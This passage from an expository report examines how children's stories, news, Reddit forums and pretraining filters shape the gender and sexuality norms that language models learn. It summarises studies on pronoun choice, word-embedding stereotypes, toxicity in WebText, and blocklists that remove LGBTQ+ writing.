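The Pudding's team then asked its readers to continue a story in at most three sentences. Each person got a version with one of seven animals, and the instructions did not mention gender. In one version, a bear says it is going to the river, and the text stops when the bear arrives. Of the 1,327 people who replied, 39.8% called the animal "he" and 13.4% called it "she". The rest used "it" or "they", or repeated a noun such as "the bear". The respondents were volunteers from one website's audience, and more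 were women than men, so they are not a representative sample of the public. They used "he" about three times as often as "she", compared with twice as often in the books.

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave nearly the same story prompt to six models from 2024 and 2025. They used seven animals and four settings (river, farm, kitchen and store), and varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They collected 50 stories for each combination, or 23,800 in total, then used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal. In a check of 200 stories, the software found every female character but wrongly labelled some others as female, so the count of female characters is more likely to be too high than too low.

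| Stories | He | She | Neutral or no pronoun | "She" as a share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture books | 66.1% | 31.3% | 2.6% | 32% |
| 1,327 people (river) | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% | 25% |
| Six models (river) | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% | 8% |
| Six models (all settings) | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 11.5% | 3.2% | 85.3% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 27.9% | 0.2% | 71.9% | under 1% |
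| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.3% | 3.8% | 62.0% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7% | 1.7% | 35.6% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.2% | 1.8% | 33.0% | 3% |

The figures in the neutral column are not fully comparable, because the 2.6% for picture books leaves out animals that a book refers to only by name, while the figures for people and models include them. It is also easy to avoid pronouns in a three-sentence story. The last column avoids both problems by counting only characters with a gender. Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but people answered only the river version. On that version alone, the models were a little under five times less likely to do so.

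Only 5% of the models' gendered animals were female, compared with about a third in picture books, so the models weren't simply copying the books. They also made birds neutral in 96% of stories and cats in 82%, using words like "it" or "the cat", although these are the animals most likely to be female in the books.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that the companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unclear. Walsh calls this "our hypothesis", and the study could not test it because most of the models are proprietary. Picture books are a tiny part of any pretraining corpus, and the models could also have learned to use "it" from writing about wildlife or farming, which often uses the word for animals. People, who had no company policy to follow, also avoided a gender in nearly half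 of their stories.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only part of the result. Suppose a model started with the people's answers and made gendered characters neutral at random until 65.6% were neutral, as in the models' river stories. Female characters would still make up 8.7% of the total, but the models produced only 2.8%. Dogs show this more clearly. In the river stories, the models made dogs neutral less often than people did (36% against 43%). Yet across all settings, the models made only 19 of 3,400 dogs female (0.6%), compared with 12.7% for people. Something other than a preference for neutral wording must explain why the models made so few dogs female.

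Across the six models, neutral wording and the loss of female characters also seem to vary separately. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, but its split between "he" and "she" was the closest to people's. Mistral Medium used a lot of neutral wording and had almost no female characters, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and also had hardly any. Models don't make characters male by default in every kind of story. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that stories about human workers had female characters around 65% to over 80% of the time.

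OLMo 3 would be the easiest model to examine for the cause, because it is open. Researchers could give the same prompt to its base model and to the finished assistant. If the base model already uses "it" for birds and "he" for dogs, the habit comes from pretraining. If the base model writes as many female animals as people do, post-training removed them.

Neutral wording may also affect children less than it appears to, because parents can add gender when they read aloud. In a 1987 study that Publishers Weekly describes in *The Sneaky Gender Bias in Picture Books Animal Characters*, mothers reading aloud called animals with no stated gender male 95% of the time.

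## What gender norms does news carry?

A journalist covering a cabinet meeting has to name the ministers who attended, whereas a novelist can make any character a woman. But journalists still choose which meetings to cover, whom to quote and how to describe people. Across millions of articles, these choices produce statistical patterns that a model can learn, such as how often "she said" follows a quotation or "mother of two" follows a woman's name.

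Some developers add a dedicated news collection to a pretraining corpus. RoBERTa's collection, CC-News, came from an archive of news sites that Common Crawl keeps separate from its general crawl. Another collection, RealNews, consists of 120 GB of articles from 2016 to 2019 taken from Common Crawl, according to *taz2024full* (Urchs, Thurner and colleagues, 2025). News also enters corpora mixed with other web pages from a general crawl, as articles from the New York Times and Al Jazeera did in C4.

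Both routes favour articles that anyone can read for free. Urchs and colleagues faced this limit when they collected 1.8 million articles that *taz*, a left-leaning Berlin newspaper, published between 1980 and 2024. No other German newspaper gave them free access to its archive. Even *taz* supplied fewer articles per year after 2004, possibly because it began to charge for more of its content.

### Whom the news covers and quotes

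The Global Media Monitoring Project has counted the people in the news on one day every five years since 1995. On 6 May 2025, its teams in 94 countries went through 30,049 stories featuring 58,563 people. Macharia, Dueñas Guzmán and Molina (2025) report in *Who Makes the News?* that women were 26% of the people in newspapers, radio and television, and 29% of those on news websites. Women's share in print and broadcast news rose from 17% in 1995 to 24% in 2010, but has risen only two points since.

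| Women as a share of people in the news, 2025 | Newspapers, radio, television | News websites |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 22% | 24% |
| Economy | 25% | 27% |
| Science and health | 36% | 36% |
| Celebrity, arts and media | 43% | 54% |
| Sport | 15% | 14% |
| Experts, on any topic | 23% | 28% |
| Spokespersons, on any topic | 23% | 25% |
| People describing their own experience | 42% | 39% |

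A single day's news can be unusual. The conclave to elect a new pope opened on 7 May, and all its electors were men. That may be why women's share of social and legal news, which includes religion, fell from 32% in 2020 to 27%. The flat trend since 2010 is better evidence than the figure for any one topic.

Journalists also describe women and men differently. The older media identified 16% of women by family status, such as wife or mother, but only 5% of men. They portrayed 10% of women and 5% of men as victims. Newspapers gave the age of 37% of women and 31% of men.

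News outlets directly quote the women and men they mention at similar rates. Newspapers quoted about half of each group, and websites quoted 46% of the women and 45% of the men. So if "he said" is more common than "she said" in news text, the main reason is that men appear in more stories.

These figures also give a rough idea of how much a reporter's gender affects women's share of the people in the news. In the older media, women were 29% of the people in stories by female reporters and 24% in stories by male reporters. Women reported 42% of the stories. If they had reported all of them, and women had still made up 29% of the people in those stories, women's overall share would have risen by only about three points. The gap between female and male reporters is wider on websites, at nine points, but some of it could come from differences in the topics they cover, such as the small number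 of women who report on sport.

### One German newspaper over four decades

Urchs and colleagues used software to identify the women and men in 1.8 million *taz* articles. It first finds the people in each article and groups the different names used for each one, so that "Angela Merkel" and "Merkel" count as one person. It then links pronouns to each person. Someone referred to mostly as "sie" (she) counts as a woman, and someone referred to mostly as "er" (he) counts as a man. The software excludes anyone without a linked pronoun.

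Finally, it collects every sentence that mentions the person and examines the description. It scores the tone of these sentences from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and looks for words that are unusually common around each gender. The measure for this is pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*)) ]

Suppose 2% of sentences contain "young", 40% mention a woman, and 1.2% do both. If the two were unrelated, only 0.8% of sentences would do both. The actual rate is 1.5 times that, which gives a PMI of about 0.58. A PMI of zero would mean that "young" and women appear together exactly as often as chance predicts.

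Other researchers infer gender from names. In the dissertation *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing*, Urchs (2025) gives the example of Canada's Gender Gap Tracker, which sends the names of people in the news to an outside service. This method can classify people even when an article never calls them "he" or "she", but it depends on the cultural assumptions about names built into the service.

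Men clearly outnumbered women in *taz* during the 1990s and 2000s. The gap narrowed from the 2010s, and by 2023 women were 47% of the people mentioned and received 45% of the mentions. *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, a follow-up by Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025), used a revised version of the software and reported lower figures for the same year, 43% and 39%. A difference of a few points between years may therefore mean little. The long-term rise is larger, with women's share of the people mentioned going from 32% in 2004 to 43% in 2023 in the follow-up.

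The follow-up also counted 17,089 direct quotations in its report for 2023, of which 38% came from women. Women and men both had 18 or 19 direct quotations per hundred mentions, so the imbalance again reflects who appears in the articles. Urchs and colleagues write that *taz* paraphrased women more often over the whole period, but in 2023 about 72% of the quotations from each gender were direct.

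Their findings on how news describes women and men are mixed. The first study found the tone around women slightly more negative throughout the period. In 2023 the difference was only 0.01, and with the revised software it was zero to two decimal places, so this is weak evidence of a norm. The adjectives differed little by gender, but the nouns differed more. The ten nouns listed for women in 2023 included "mother", "children" and "daughter", while the ten for men included "president", "party" and "country", but also "son".

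Writers in German also often use a masculine noun such as "Lehrer" (teachers) for a group of any gender. This treats men as the default, like the English use of "man" for people in general, and counting women and men would not detect it. The software flagged this generic masculine in 81% of the articles in the 2023 report, and inclusive forms such as "Lehrer:innen" in about 1%.

### Word vectors from Google News

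The best-known result on news and gender concerns word vectors, also called embeddings, rather than a language model. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined word vectors trained on Google News articles. Word vectors can be used to solve analogies by arithmetic. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen". The same steps starting from "computer programmer" led to "homemaker".

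To look for such pairs systematically, Bolukbasi and colleagues scored two words *x* and *y* by how closely the difference between them pointed in the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he":

cos(*she* − *he*, *x* − *y*)

They counted only pairs whose vectors were fairly close together, so that the two words had related meanings. Ten American crowdworkers then judged each of 150 pairs. At least half of them considered 29 pairs stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", and 72 appropriate, such as "queen" and "king".

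Critics, including Malvina Nissim and colleagues in 2020, later objected that analogy tests can create the stereotype they report. The usual software excludes the words in the question from the possible answers. For "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it cannot return "doctor", even if that is the closest word. The pair search also can never return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor", because the difference between a word and itself is zero and has no direction. The famous analogy is therefore poor evidence of how strongly the vectors linked programming with men.

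Another test in the same study avoids this problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations on a line from "she" to "he". "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were closest to "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were closest to "he". The positions correlated moderately with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was (rank correlation 0.51), and more strongly with the same jobs' positions in vectors from a general web crawl (0.81). The news articles therefore seem to have carried much the same occupational stereotypes as the wider web, despite having professional writers and editors.

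The study also shows that counting words can mislead an audit of news. "Male nurse" was several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention gender when they find it surprising. Counting neighbouring words would therefore make nursing look like a man's job. The vectors put "nurse" closer to women because they draw on all the contexts in which the word appears.

### Sexual and gender minorities in the news

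Only five *taz* articles in 44 years contained any of the newer German pronouns that some nonbinary people use, so Urchs and colleagues could report nothing about nonbinary people. Devinney, Björklund and Björklund faced the same scarcity in *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish*, so they compared 100,000 English and 100,000 Swedish news and magazine articles, collected in 2019, with about 66,000 English web documents by or about LGBTQ+ people from early 2020.

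The researchers used a topic model, which groups words that tend to appear together, in this case in the same sentence. They set it to find 15 topics and started one with feminine words, one with masculine words, and one with neutral or nonbinary words. They then read the words the model added to those three.

"He" was 2.53 times as common as "she" in the English news, so "she" made up 28% of the uses of the two pronouns. Its share was almost the same in the Swedish news and 44% in the LGBTQ+ text. The feminine topic was about family, relationships and communication in all three collections, even when the starting words did not include "mother" or "wife". The masculine topic varied more. It was about crime and punishment in the Swedish news, and about death and Christianity in the LGBTQ+ text. It had no particular theme in the English news and resembled the topic for people in general, which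 suggests that men were the default there too.

Nonbinary people were almost absent from both news collections. Words such as "nonbinary" and "genderqueer" made up 0.05% of the neutral starting words that appeared in the English news, compared with 3.75% in the LGBTQ+ text. The third topic became recognisably about people only in the LGBTQ+ text, where it included words such as "accept", "different" and "love". Part of this contrast arises because Devinney and colleagues found most of the LGBTQ+ documents by searching for lists of words that included "nonbinary". Their comparison still shows that a model could learn little about nonbinary people from ordinary news of that time.

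Gay and lesbian people have appeared in the news much more often, and the wording of that coverage matters more. In *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020) studied 93,977 paragraphs about LGBTQ people in the New York Times from 1986 to 2015. They looked for four signs that a text portrays people as less than human: negative judgements of them, denial that they control their own actions, moral disgust, and comparisons with vermin.

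Their simplest measure of negative judgement averages ratings of a paragraph's words, from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). A sympathetic report of an attack on a gay man scores low, because the measure captures the paragraph's tone rather than the writer's regard for him. So they also used a list of verbs with separate scores for the writer's view of each party. For "attack", the attacker gets −0.6 and the victim +0.23. For another measure, they trained word vectors on each year's articles and examined the words closest to "gay" and "homosexual".

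Over the 30 years, the paragraphs about LGBTQ people became more positive. But paragraphs with "homosexual" were more negative than those with "gay", and the two words grew further apart in meaning. By 2015 the words closest to "gay" included "couples", "marriage" and "equality", while those closest to "homosexual" included "bestiality", "pedophilia" and "adultery".

An editorial rule probably explains part of this split. By 2013 the New York Times allowed "homosexual" only in references to sexual activity or clinical orientation, and in quotations and paraphrases. In 2014 the word appeared in 208 paragraphs, while "gay" appeared in 3,669. As reporters stopped using "homosexual", a larger share of its uses would have come from people they quoted, including opponents of gay rights. A model trained on these articles could therefore link the word with disgust even though the newspaper's coverage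 of gay people was becoming more favourable.

### A fault of the news or a record of who holds office?

Some of the imbalance reflects the facts accurately. An article that named only men as electors of the pope in 2025 was correct. The presidents of Russia, Ukraine and the United States were also all men in 2023, which may be why "president" appeared so often near mentions of men in *taz* that year.

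Measures of gender equality in society fail to predict 65% to 75% of the variation between countries in how equal their news is. Macharia and colleagues, who argue that the news is much more unequal than society, describe this figure as the share of the inequality that reality cannot explain. But the figure doesn't measure the gap between women and men in the news. If women's share of the news were exactly half their share of public jobs in every country, their share of jobs would predict all the variation, yet the news would still underrepresent women by half.

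Comparing the news with a particular profession is more useful. Women were 25% of the lawyers and judges who appeared in the older media in 2025. Macharia and colleagues cite International Bar Association research in 11 countries, which found that women were 47% of lawyers and 38% of senior lawyers. The two sets of figures cover different sets of countries, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily. Garg and colleagues' finding on job stereotypes in Google News is consistent with this gap.

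A newspaper's coverage can be unbalanced overall even if every article is accurate. For example, a report on a men's football match should name the men who played, but an editor chose to cover that match instead of a women's match on the same day.

If unequal coverage is a fault, developers have a reason to change the mix of articles. Urchs and colleagues tried this in their follow-up by removing 17,796 *taz* articles that mentioned men but no women. They report that the remaining corpus was close to parity, which is hard to reconcile with their published counts. In 2004 the corpus had 8,534 more men than women. The removed articles averaged two men each, and only around 500 came from any one year in that period, so removing them would reduce the gap by about 1,000. Removing articles also doesn't add any coverage of women. For example, one removed article was about the football club Eintracht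 Frankfurt, and a model trained without such reports would learn less about men's football without learning more about women's.

If the coverage is a record, it is worth keeping, because a model should know who was chancellor in 1995. But that doesn't mean the model should use the same proportions of men and women for people it invents. Urchs's dissertation defines a fair system as one whose output reflects the real distribution of genders without adding to the disparity. This is a cautious standard, since it accepts whatever inequality exists in the world. Even by this standard, if the bar association's figure is roughly right, a model should make nearly half of its imaginary lawyers women, rather than the quarter it would get by copying the news.

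During pretraining, the same sentences about male ministers teach a model both who the ministers were and which pronoun to expect for the next minister. Experiments that train models further on partisan news or on news about LGBTQ+ issues test how much such coverage changes a model's behaviour.

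## What gender norms do online forums carry?

Forum posts go straight online, without the editor's review that news articles usually get, and other users then vote on how prominent each post should be. Developers train models on forum posts and have also used forum votes to choose other web pages for training.

Much of the research concerns Reddit, an American site with thousands of separate communities, called subreddits, whose names begin with "r/".

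### Choosing web pages by votes

Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe how OpenAI built WebText, the corpus on which it trained GPT-2 in 2019. They had found many Common Crawl pages unintelligible, and paying people to pick out the good ones would have been far too expensive. So they relied on Reddit users' choices, collecting pages linked from posts with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A new post starts at 1, so two extra upvotes were enough. WebText contained about 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text, with no links from after December 2017.

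The developers treated karma as a sign that other users found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny". This rule has nothing to do with gender on its face, but it meant that Reddit's voters shaped the corpus according to their own interests. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues object to the rule for this reason in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), and point out that Reddit's users were disproportionately male.

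The rule also remained in use after GPT-2. GPT-3's training text included an expanded version of WebText, and EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2* applied the same minimum score to links from 2005 to April 2020.

WebText contains pages linked from Reddit but not the Reddit discussion around them. A woman's post asking whether to leave her husband usually has no link, so it would have added nothing to the corpus, however many votes it received. A political community that shares dozens of articles a day could have added a great deal. Selecting pages by links therefore favours communities that pass on news over those where people describe their own lives. The size of this effect is hard to judge because OpenAI never released WebText.

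### Who uses Reddit, and who may train on it

In a survey that Pew Research Center ran from January to June 2026, 27% of American men and 23% of American women said they used Reddit. Women slightly outnumber men among US adults, so these figures would make women about 47% of the site's adult American users. Kuntz and Silva used a 2016 figure of 31% for women's share in their estimate of who wrote GPT-3's training text. The older figure is the better match for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on links from 2020 or earlier, but a poor description of Reddit now. The share of US adults who use the site also grew from 18% in 2021 to 26% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025).

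Reddit use among Americans varies more by age and education than by gender. In 2026, 40% of adults under 30 used Reddit, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over, and college graduates were three times as likely to use it as people with no education beyond high school. A 25-year-old's view of marriage is therefore much easier to find there than a 70-year-old's.

Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its posts, and both companies may train models on them. The Google deal, announced in February 2024, is worth $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). Licensing brought in $39 million in the first quarter of 2026, about 6% of Reddit's revenue, Quartz (2026) reported.

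These arrangements may not last. In its annual filing, Reddit (2026) expected $118.9 million in 2026 from existing long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing, but only $24.8 million in 2027. In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access, according to The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content*. Reddit announced no new deals with its next quarterly results, and its shares fell 21% (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). From the fourth quarter, Reddit plans to test a version of the site that only logged-in users can read, partly to stop AI companies from copying its content (Vargas, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, 2026).

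If Reddit goes through with this, outside researchers may also find it harder to collect the posts. A licence shows that a company is allowed to train on the posts, but not how much of its training text they make up.

### Finding a community's own stereotypes

The usual tests for gender stereotypes start from a list of words, such as jobs or school subjects, and measure which gender each word is closer to. These tests can miss a community's stereotypes if they involve words that aren't on the list. *Discovering and Categorising Language Biases in Reddit* (Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that starts from the community's own vocabulary instead.

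Their main case was r/TheRedPill, a forum about "sexual strategy" for men with around 300,000 users at the time. It belongs to a loose group of misogynist communities known as the manosphere, and its members believe that society oppresses men rather than women. Ferrer and colleagues trained word vectors on 2.8 million of its comments, written between 2012 and 2018, and on nothing else. Like Garg and colleagues, they averaged the vectors of words for women into one point, *f*, and those of words for men into another, *m*, but they compared angles instead of distances. The score of any other word *w* is

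cos(*w*, *f*) − cos(*w*, *m*)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A word with a cosine of 0.40 to the women's point and 0.18 to the men's scores 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22, so the community tends to use it in the same contexts as words for women. Reversing the subtraction gives the words closest to men.

The researchers then kept the 300 adjectives closest to each gender and used a clustering algorithm to sort each list into 45 groups of similar words. They used a semantic dictionary to label each group with a topic, such as "power, organizing", and ranked the topics by how many groups they covered. A separate program rated the tone of the words from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

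The grouping matters because scores for single words are unreliable. "Casual" and "flirtatious" were among the adjectives closest to women, and "visionary" and "tactician" among those closest to men, but "tactician" appears just 29 times in 2.8 million comments. The men's list also includes "leary" and "gurian", which look like surnames that the software mistook for adjectives. The topics are more reliable, and hardly changed when Ferrer and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten random halves of the comments, and again using only words that appear at least 100 times. The ranking in a follow-up, *Discovering and Interpreting Biased Concepts in Online Communities* (2020), takes account of both how often people use the words and how strongly the words lean towards a gender.

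For comparison, Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to r/dating_advice, a forum that bans sexist remarks, and to existing word vectors trained on Google News.

| Topic (rank among words close to women / men) | r/TheRedPill | r/dating_advice | Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy and physiology | 1st / 25th | Both below 10th | 5th / 11th |
| Intimate and sexual relationships | 2nd / 30th | Both below 10th | Both below 10th |
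| Judgements of appearance | 3rd / 40th | 6th / 2nd | 9th / 29th |
| Power and organising | 61st / 1st | 51st / 3rd | 8th / 4th |

The researchers used a different number of words for each source, so comparing women and men within a column is more informative than comparing exact ranks across columns.

On r/TheRedPill, the words most closely associated with women are about bodies, sex and looks, while those most closely associated with men are about power. Google News also associates women with bodies and looks, but less strongly. The forum therefore seems to carry, in part, a stronger version of a norm also found in professional journalism.

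On r/TheRedPill, the words for judging women's appearance were surprisingly positive. Their average score for tone was +0.475, much higher than that of any of the main topics for men. A community can treat women mainly as objects to be rated while using a lot of compliments. Someone searching the forum only for insults would find plenty but miss this pattern.

Standard tests for gender stereotypes can miss a forum's misogyny. Ferrer and colleagues ran three common tests on r/TheRedPill and found that its users linked men with careers and women with family, but did not significantly link men with science or women with the arts. Google News showed all three stereotypes. By this measure, the newspapers look more biased than the misogynist forum, but the forum's collection of text is much smaller, so a null result is weak evidence that a stereotype is absent.

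On r/dating_advice, the groups of words closest to men included one with "irresponsible" and "unreliable", one with "narcissistic", "misogynistic" and "arrogant", and one with only "abusive". Ferrer and colleagues interpret this as a negative bias against men. It could also come from people describing particular bad partners, since "my ex was abusive" and "men are abusive" would move the word vectors in much the same direction. Words about power were still far closer to men than to women, and the gap was almost as large as on r/TheRedPill. Moderators can delete a sexist remark, but an association like this may build up from thousands of remarks that break no rule.

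A forum's membership is a poor guide to how much text it contributes. In 2020 r/dating_advice had about 908,000 members, three times as many as r/TheRedPill. Yet the comments Ferrer and colleagues collected contain about 150 million words from r/TheRedPill and 82 million from r/dating_advice. The average author wrote 27 comments on r/TheRedPill and nine on r/dating_advice. A fairly small group of committed people can therefore supply a large share of a corpus.

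These findings describe only forum text. The vectors summarise how two communities use words. Ferrer and colleagues did not test whether a language model trained on those comments, along with billions of other sentences, would reproduce the communities' norms.

### Pages from banned and quarantined communities

Reddit bans some communities and quarantines others, restricting access to them. Gehman and colleagues examined how many pages shared in such communities ended up in training text. WebText does not record where its pages came from, so they used OpenWebText, a public imitation built with the same 3-karma rule, and matched its links to old Reddit posts. At least 212,000 documents, or about 3%, came from links that users had shared in banned or quarantined communities.

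A comparison of OpenWebText with WebText, GPT-2's training text, found that at least 63,000 of the documents in both had been shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. WebText included at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 shared on the banned r/WhiteRights.

These figures are lower bounds because the records of who shared what are incomplete. They count linked pages rather than posts, and a user of a banned forum can link to an ordinary newspaper article, so the 3% is not an estimate of how much of the text was hateful. However, pages linked from these communities scored substantially higher than others on Perspective, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.

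One page from r/The_Donald scored 0.84 out of 1. It contains crude sexist insults about Melania Trump, but the writer seems to be attributing them to left-wing critics to accuse those critics of excusing misogyny towards conservative women. Training a model on the page makes the insults more probable whatever the writer intended.

OpenAI used a blocklist to exclude offensive subreddits when it built WebText, but 4.3% of WebText documents still scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText documents. The two corpora cover different periods, which may account for some of the gap.

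Gehman and colleagues also gave a small version of GPT-2 harmless sentence openings and generated 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the openings, at least one continuation was toxic. Further training on non-toxic documents from OpenWebText lowered the figure to 23%, while further training on toxic documents raised it to 77%. This was an intervention, so it shows that training text can cause toxic output. It is weaker evidence about forums and gender, because the documents were web pages that Reddit users had voted for, rather than forum posts, and a toxicity score covers rudeness of every kind.

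Training on novels led to worse results in the same test than training on web pages chosen by Reddit users. GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained on self-published books, produced at least one toxic continuation for 60% of the harmless openings. Even a model that writes in the style of Wikipedia did so for 44%. Gehman and colleagues found a lot of toxic text in GPT-1's books and suggest that this explains its result. We can't assume, then, that everything offensive in a model's output comes from forums.

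### People writing about themselves

Women and sexual and gender minorities also use forums to write about their own lives, on Reddit in communities such as r/TwoXChromosomes and r/asktransgender. They write in the first person, whereas a news report of a court ruling on transgender athletes describes trans people in the third person. When a trans woman asks what to wear to a job interview, her post gives a model trained on it some basis for predicting that someone writing "I" could be a trans woman, and that she could be thinking about an interview.

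People asking for advice on Reddit often give their age and gender in brackets, as in "my wife (29F) and I (27F)". If the question is about who does the dishes, the fact that two women are married is just background. This is rare in news stories, because ordinary marriages aren't newsworthy.

Removing such posts can change what a corpus associates with a group, even if nobody adds a hostile word. Suppose 10,000 sentences in a corpus mention trans people. News supplies 8,000 of them, and 90% of those are about laws, court cases or crime. Forums supply the other 2,000, and 20% of those are about the same subjects. Removing the forum sentences raises the share about these subjects from 76% to 90%.

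The numbers in that example are invented, but Devinney and colleagues' comparison of news with LGBTQ+ web documents suggests the same conclusion. Their collection was not limited to forums, though, and they did not train a language model on it to see what the model would learn.

Several common ways of building a corpus leave out personal forum posts. The WebText rule skips posts without links. The forum text in the Pile and the Common Pile is mostly technical, so its writers have little reason to mention a wife or a pregnancy. Dolma is an exception because it includes Reddit posts. Filters meant to remove hostile text can also remove writing by the people it targets. Gehman and colleagues cite research in which toxicity detectors overrated the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man".

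People's descriptions of themselves are slanted too. People tend to ask for advice when something has gone wrong, so a corpus whose only material about lesbians came from advice forums would contain too many break-ups and difficult parents. Reddit's users skew young, so it has few posts by gay men in their seventies, whose lives have been very different from those of younger gay men. Communities can also have firm ideas about who counts as a proper member.

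Dolma would be a good dataset for measuring this. If gender norms vary across its Reddit posts as widely as Johnson and colleagues found that storytelling does, an audit should examine each community separately, as Ferrer and colleagues did, rather than treat Reddit as a single source. To test how removing the communities where women and LGBTQ+ people write about themselves affects a model, researchers could train one small model on all of Dolma's Reddit posts and another without those communities, replacing the missing posts with the same amount of text from other subreddits. They could then have both models continue "My wife and I" in a post by a woman, and count how often the continuation is about being gay and how often it is about everyday life, such as doing the dishes.

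## What do filtering and machine rewriting change before training?

Most of the text in a web crawl never reaches a model. Google built C4 from a month of English web pages containing 1.4 trillion tokens, and its filters kept 156 billion, about 11%. Developers filter text to remove spam, menus, pornography and abuse, but their rules can also change which people appear in a corpus and what they are associated with.

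In a hypothetical blog post about her wedding, a woman called Ruth writes, "Last June I got married to Ana in my uncle's barn. We were the first same-sex couple in the village, and it rained all day." The rest is about the cake. Hardly anyone would find the post offensive, but several common filters would remove it.

### Blocklists

The filter used to build C4 drops any document that contains even one word from a public list of "dirty" and "naughty" words, originally compiled to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. One of the words is "sex", so software that treats a hyphen as a break between words will find it in "same-sex" and drop any document that contains that term.

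Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist and found that the list had removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text. The removed documents averaged around 1,400 tokens, over three times the length of those that stayed, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. A novel or a long discussion thread is therefore more likely to be removed than a short news item.

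The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 31% of the documents were in largely sexual clusters. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. Some of those documents may still have been abusive, since a page about politics can contain slurs, but the list clearly removed many documents that weren't pornographic.

Dodge and colleagues also checked which mentions of gender identity, sexual orientation, race and religion were associated with removal. Mentions of sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to be in removed documents. In samples of 50 removed documents for each word, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Because the samples were small, the true figures could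 plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

The list also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect model classed as African American English, compared with 6% of those it classed as white-aligned English. Black women and Black gay men who write in African American English may therefore have their text removed for two reasons.

Some newer corpora block whole websites instead. FineWeb, a large corpus from 2024, filters out adult material by web address. Ruth's post would stay in the corpus unless her blog was on a blocked site.

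### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score how abusive a text is. Developers remove texts that score above a threshold. Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can take the surrounding words into account, so Ruth's post won't necessarily be removed for containing "same-sex". But such classifiers can overestimate the toxicity of plain statements of sexual orientation, so her post may score higher if she adds "I'm a lesbian".

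Which text gets filtered out also depends on the classifier the developer picks. In the benchmark *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026; first version 2025) ran three classifiers on the same sentences from Common Crawl. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged.

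Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested a list of hate-speech terms from a database called Hatebase. "Married to" was one of its five most frequent matches, so the list would flag Ruth's opening sentence, as well as the same sentence from a woman who had married a man.

Filters can also misjudge old text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) report trying an existing toxicity classifier on out-of-copyright text, much of it from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The classifier gave high scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "army". Word lists did no better. In one collection of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

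Arnett and colleagues trained their own classifier, Celadon, which scores bias about gender and sexuality separately from other kinds. A passage gets 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies a biased belief, 2 if it states one clearly, and 3 if it promotes hatred or the superiority of a group. Celadon learned from labels that Llama 3.1 produced, and the researchers had annotated only 15 passages by hand to check such labels against.

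Even an accurate toxicity classifier would leave most gender norms in the corpus. If ninety sentences refer to a nurse as "she", all of them would stay because none is abusive.

### Quality filters

A quality filter keeps text that resembles chosen examples of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia articles, books and pages linked from Reddit apart from ordinary web pages, then favoured web pages that resembled the first group. A first-person post about a wet wedding isn't much like an encyclopedia article, so a classifier trained on Wikipedia would probably give it a low score.

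Other quality filters are simple rules. The rules for DeepMind's 2021 Gopher model check a document's length, the length of its words, how much text it repeats, and how many symbols and common English words it contains. Ruth's post would probably pass, but it might not if she had posted forty photographs with one-word captions.

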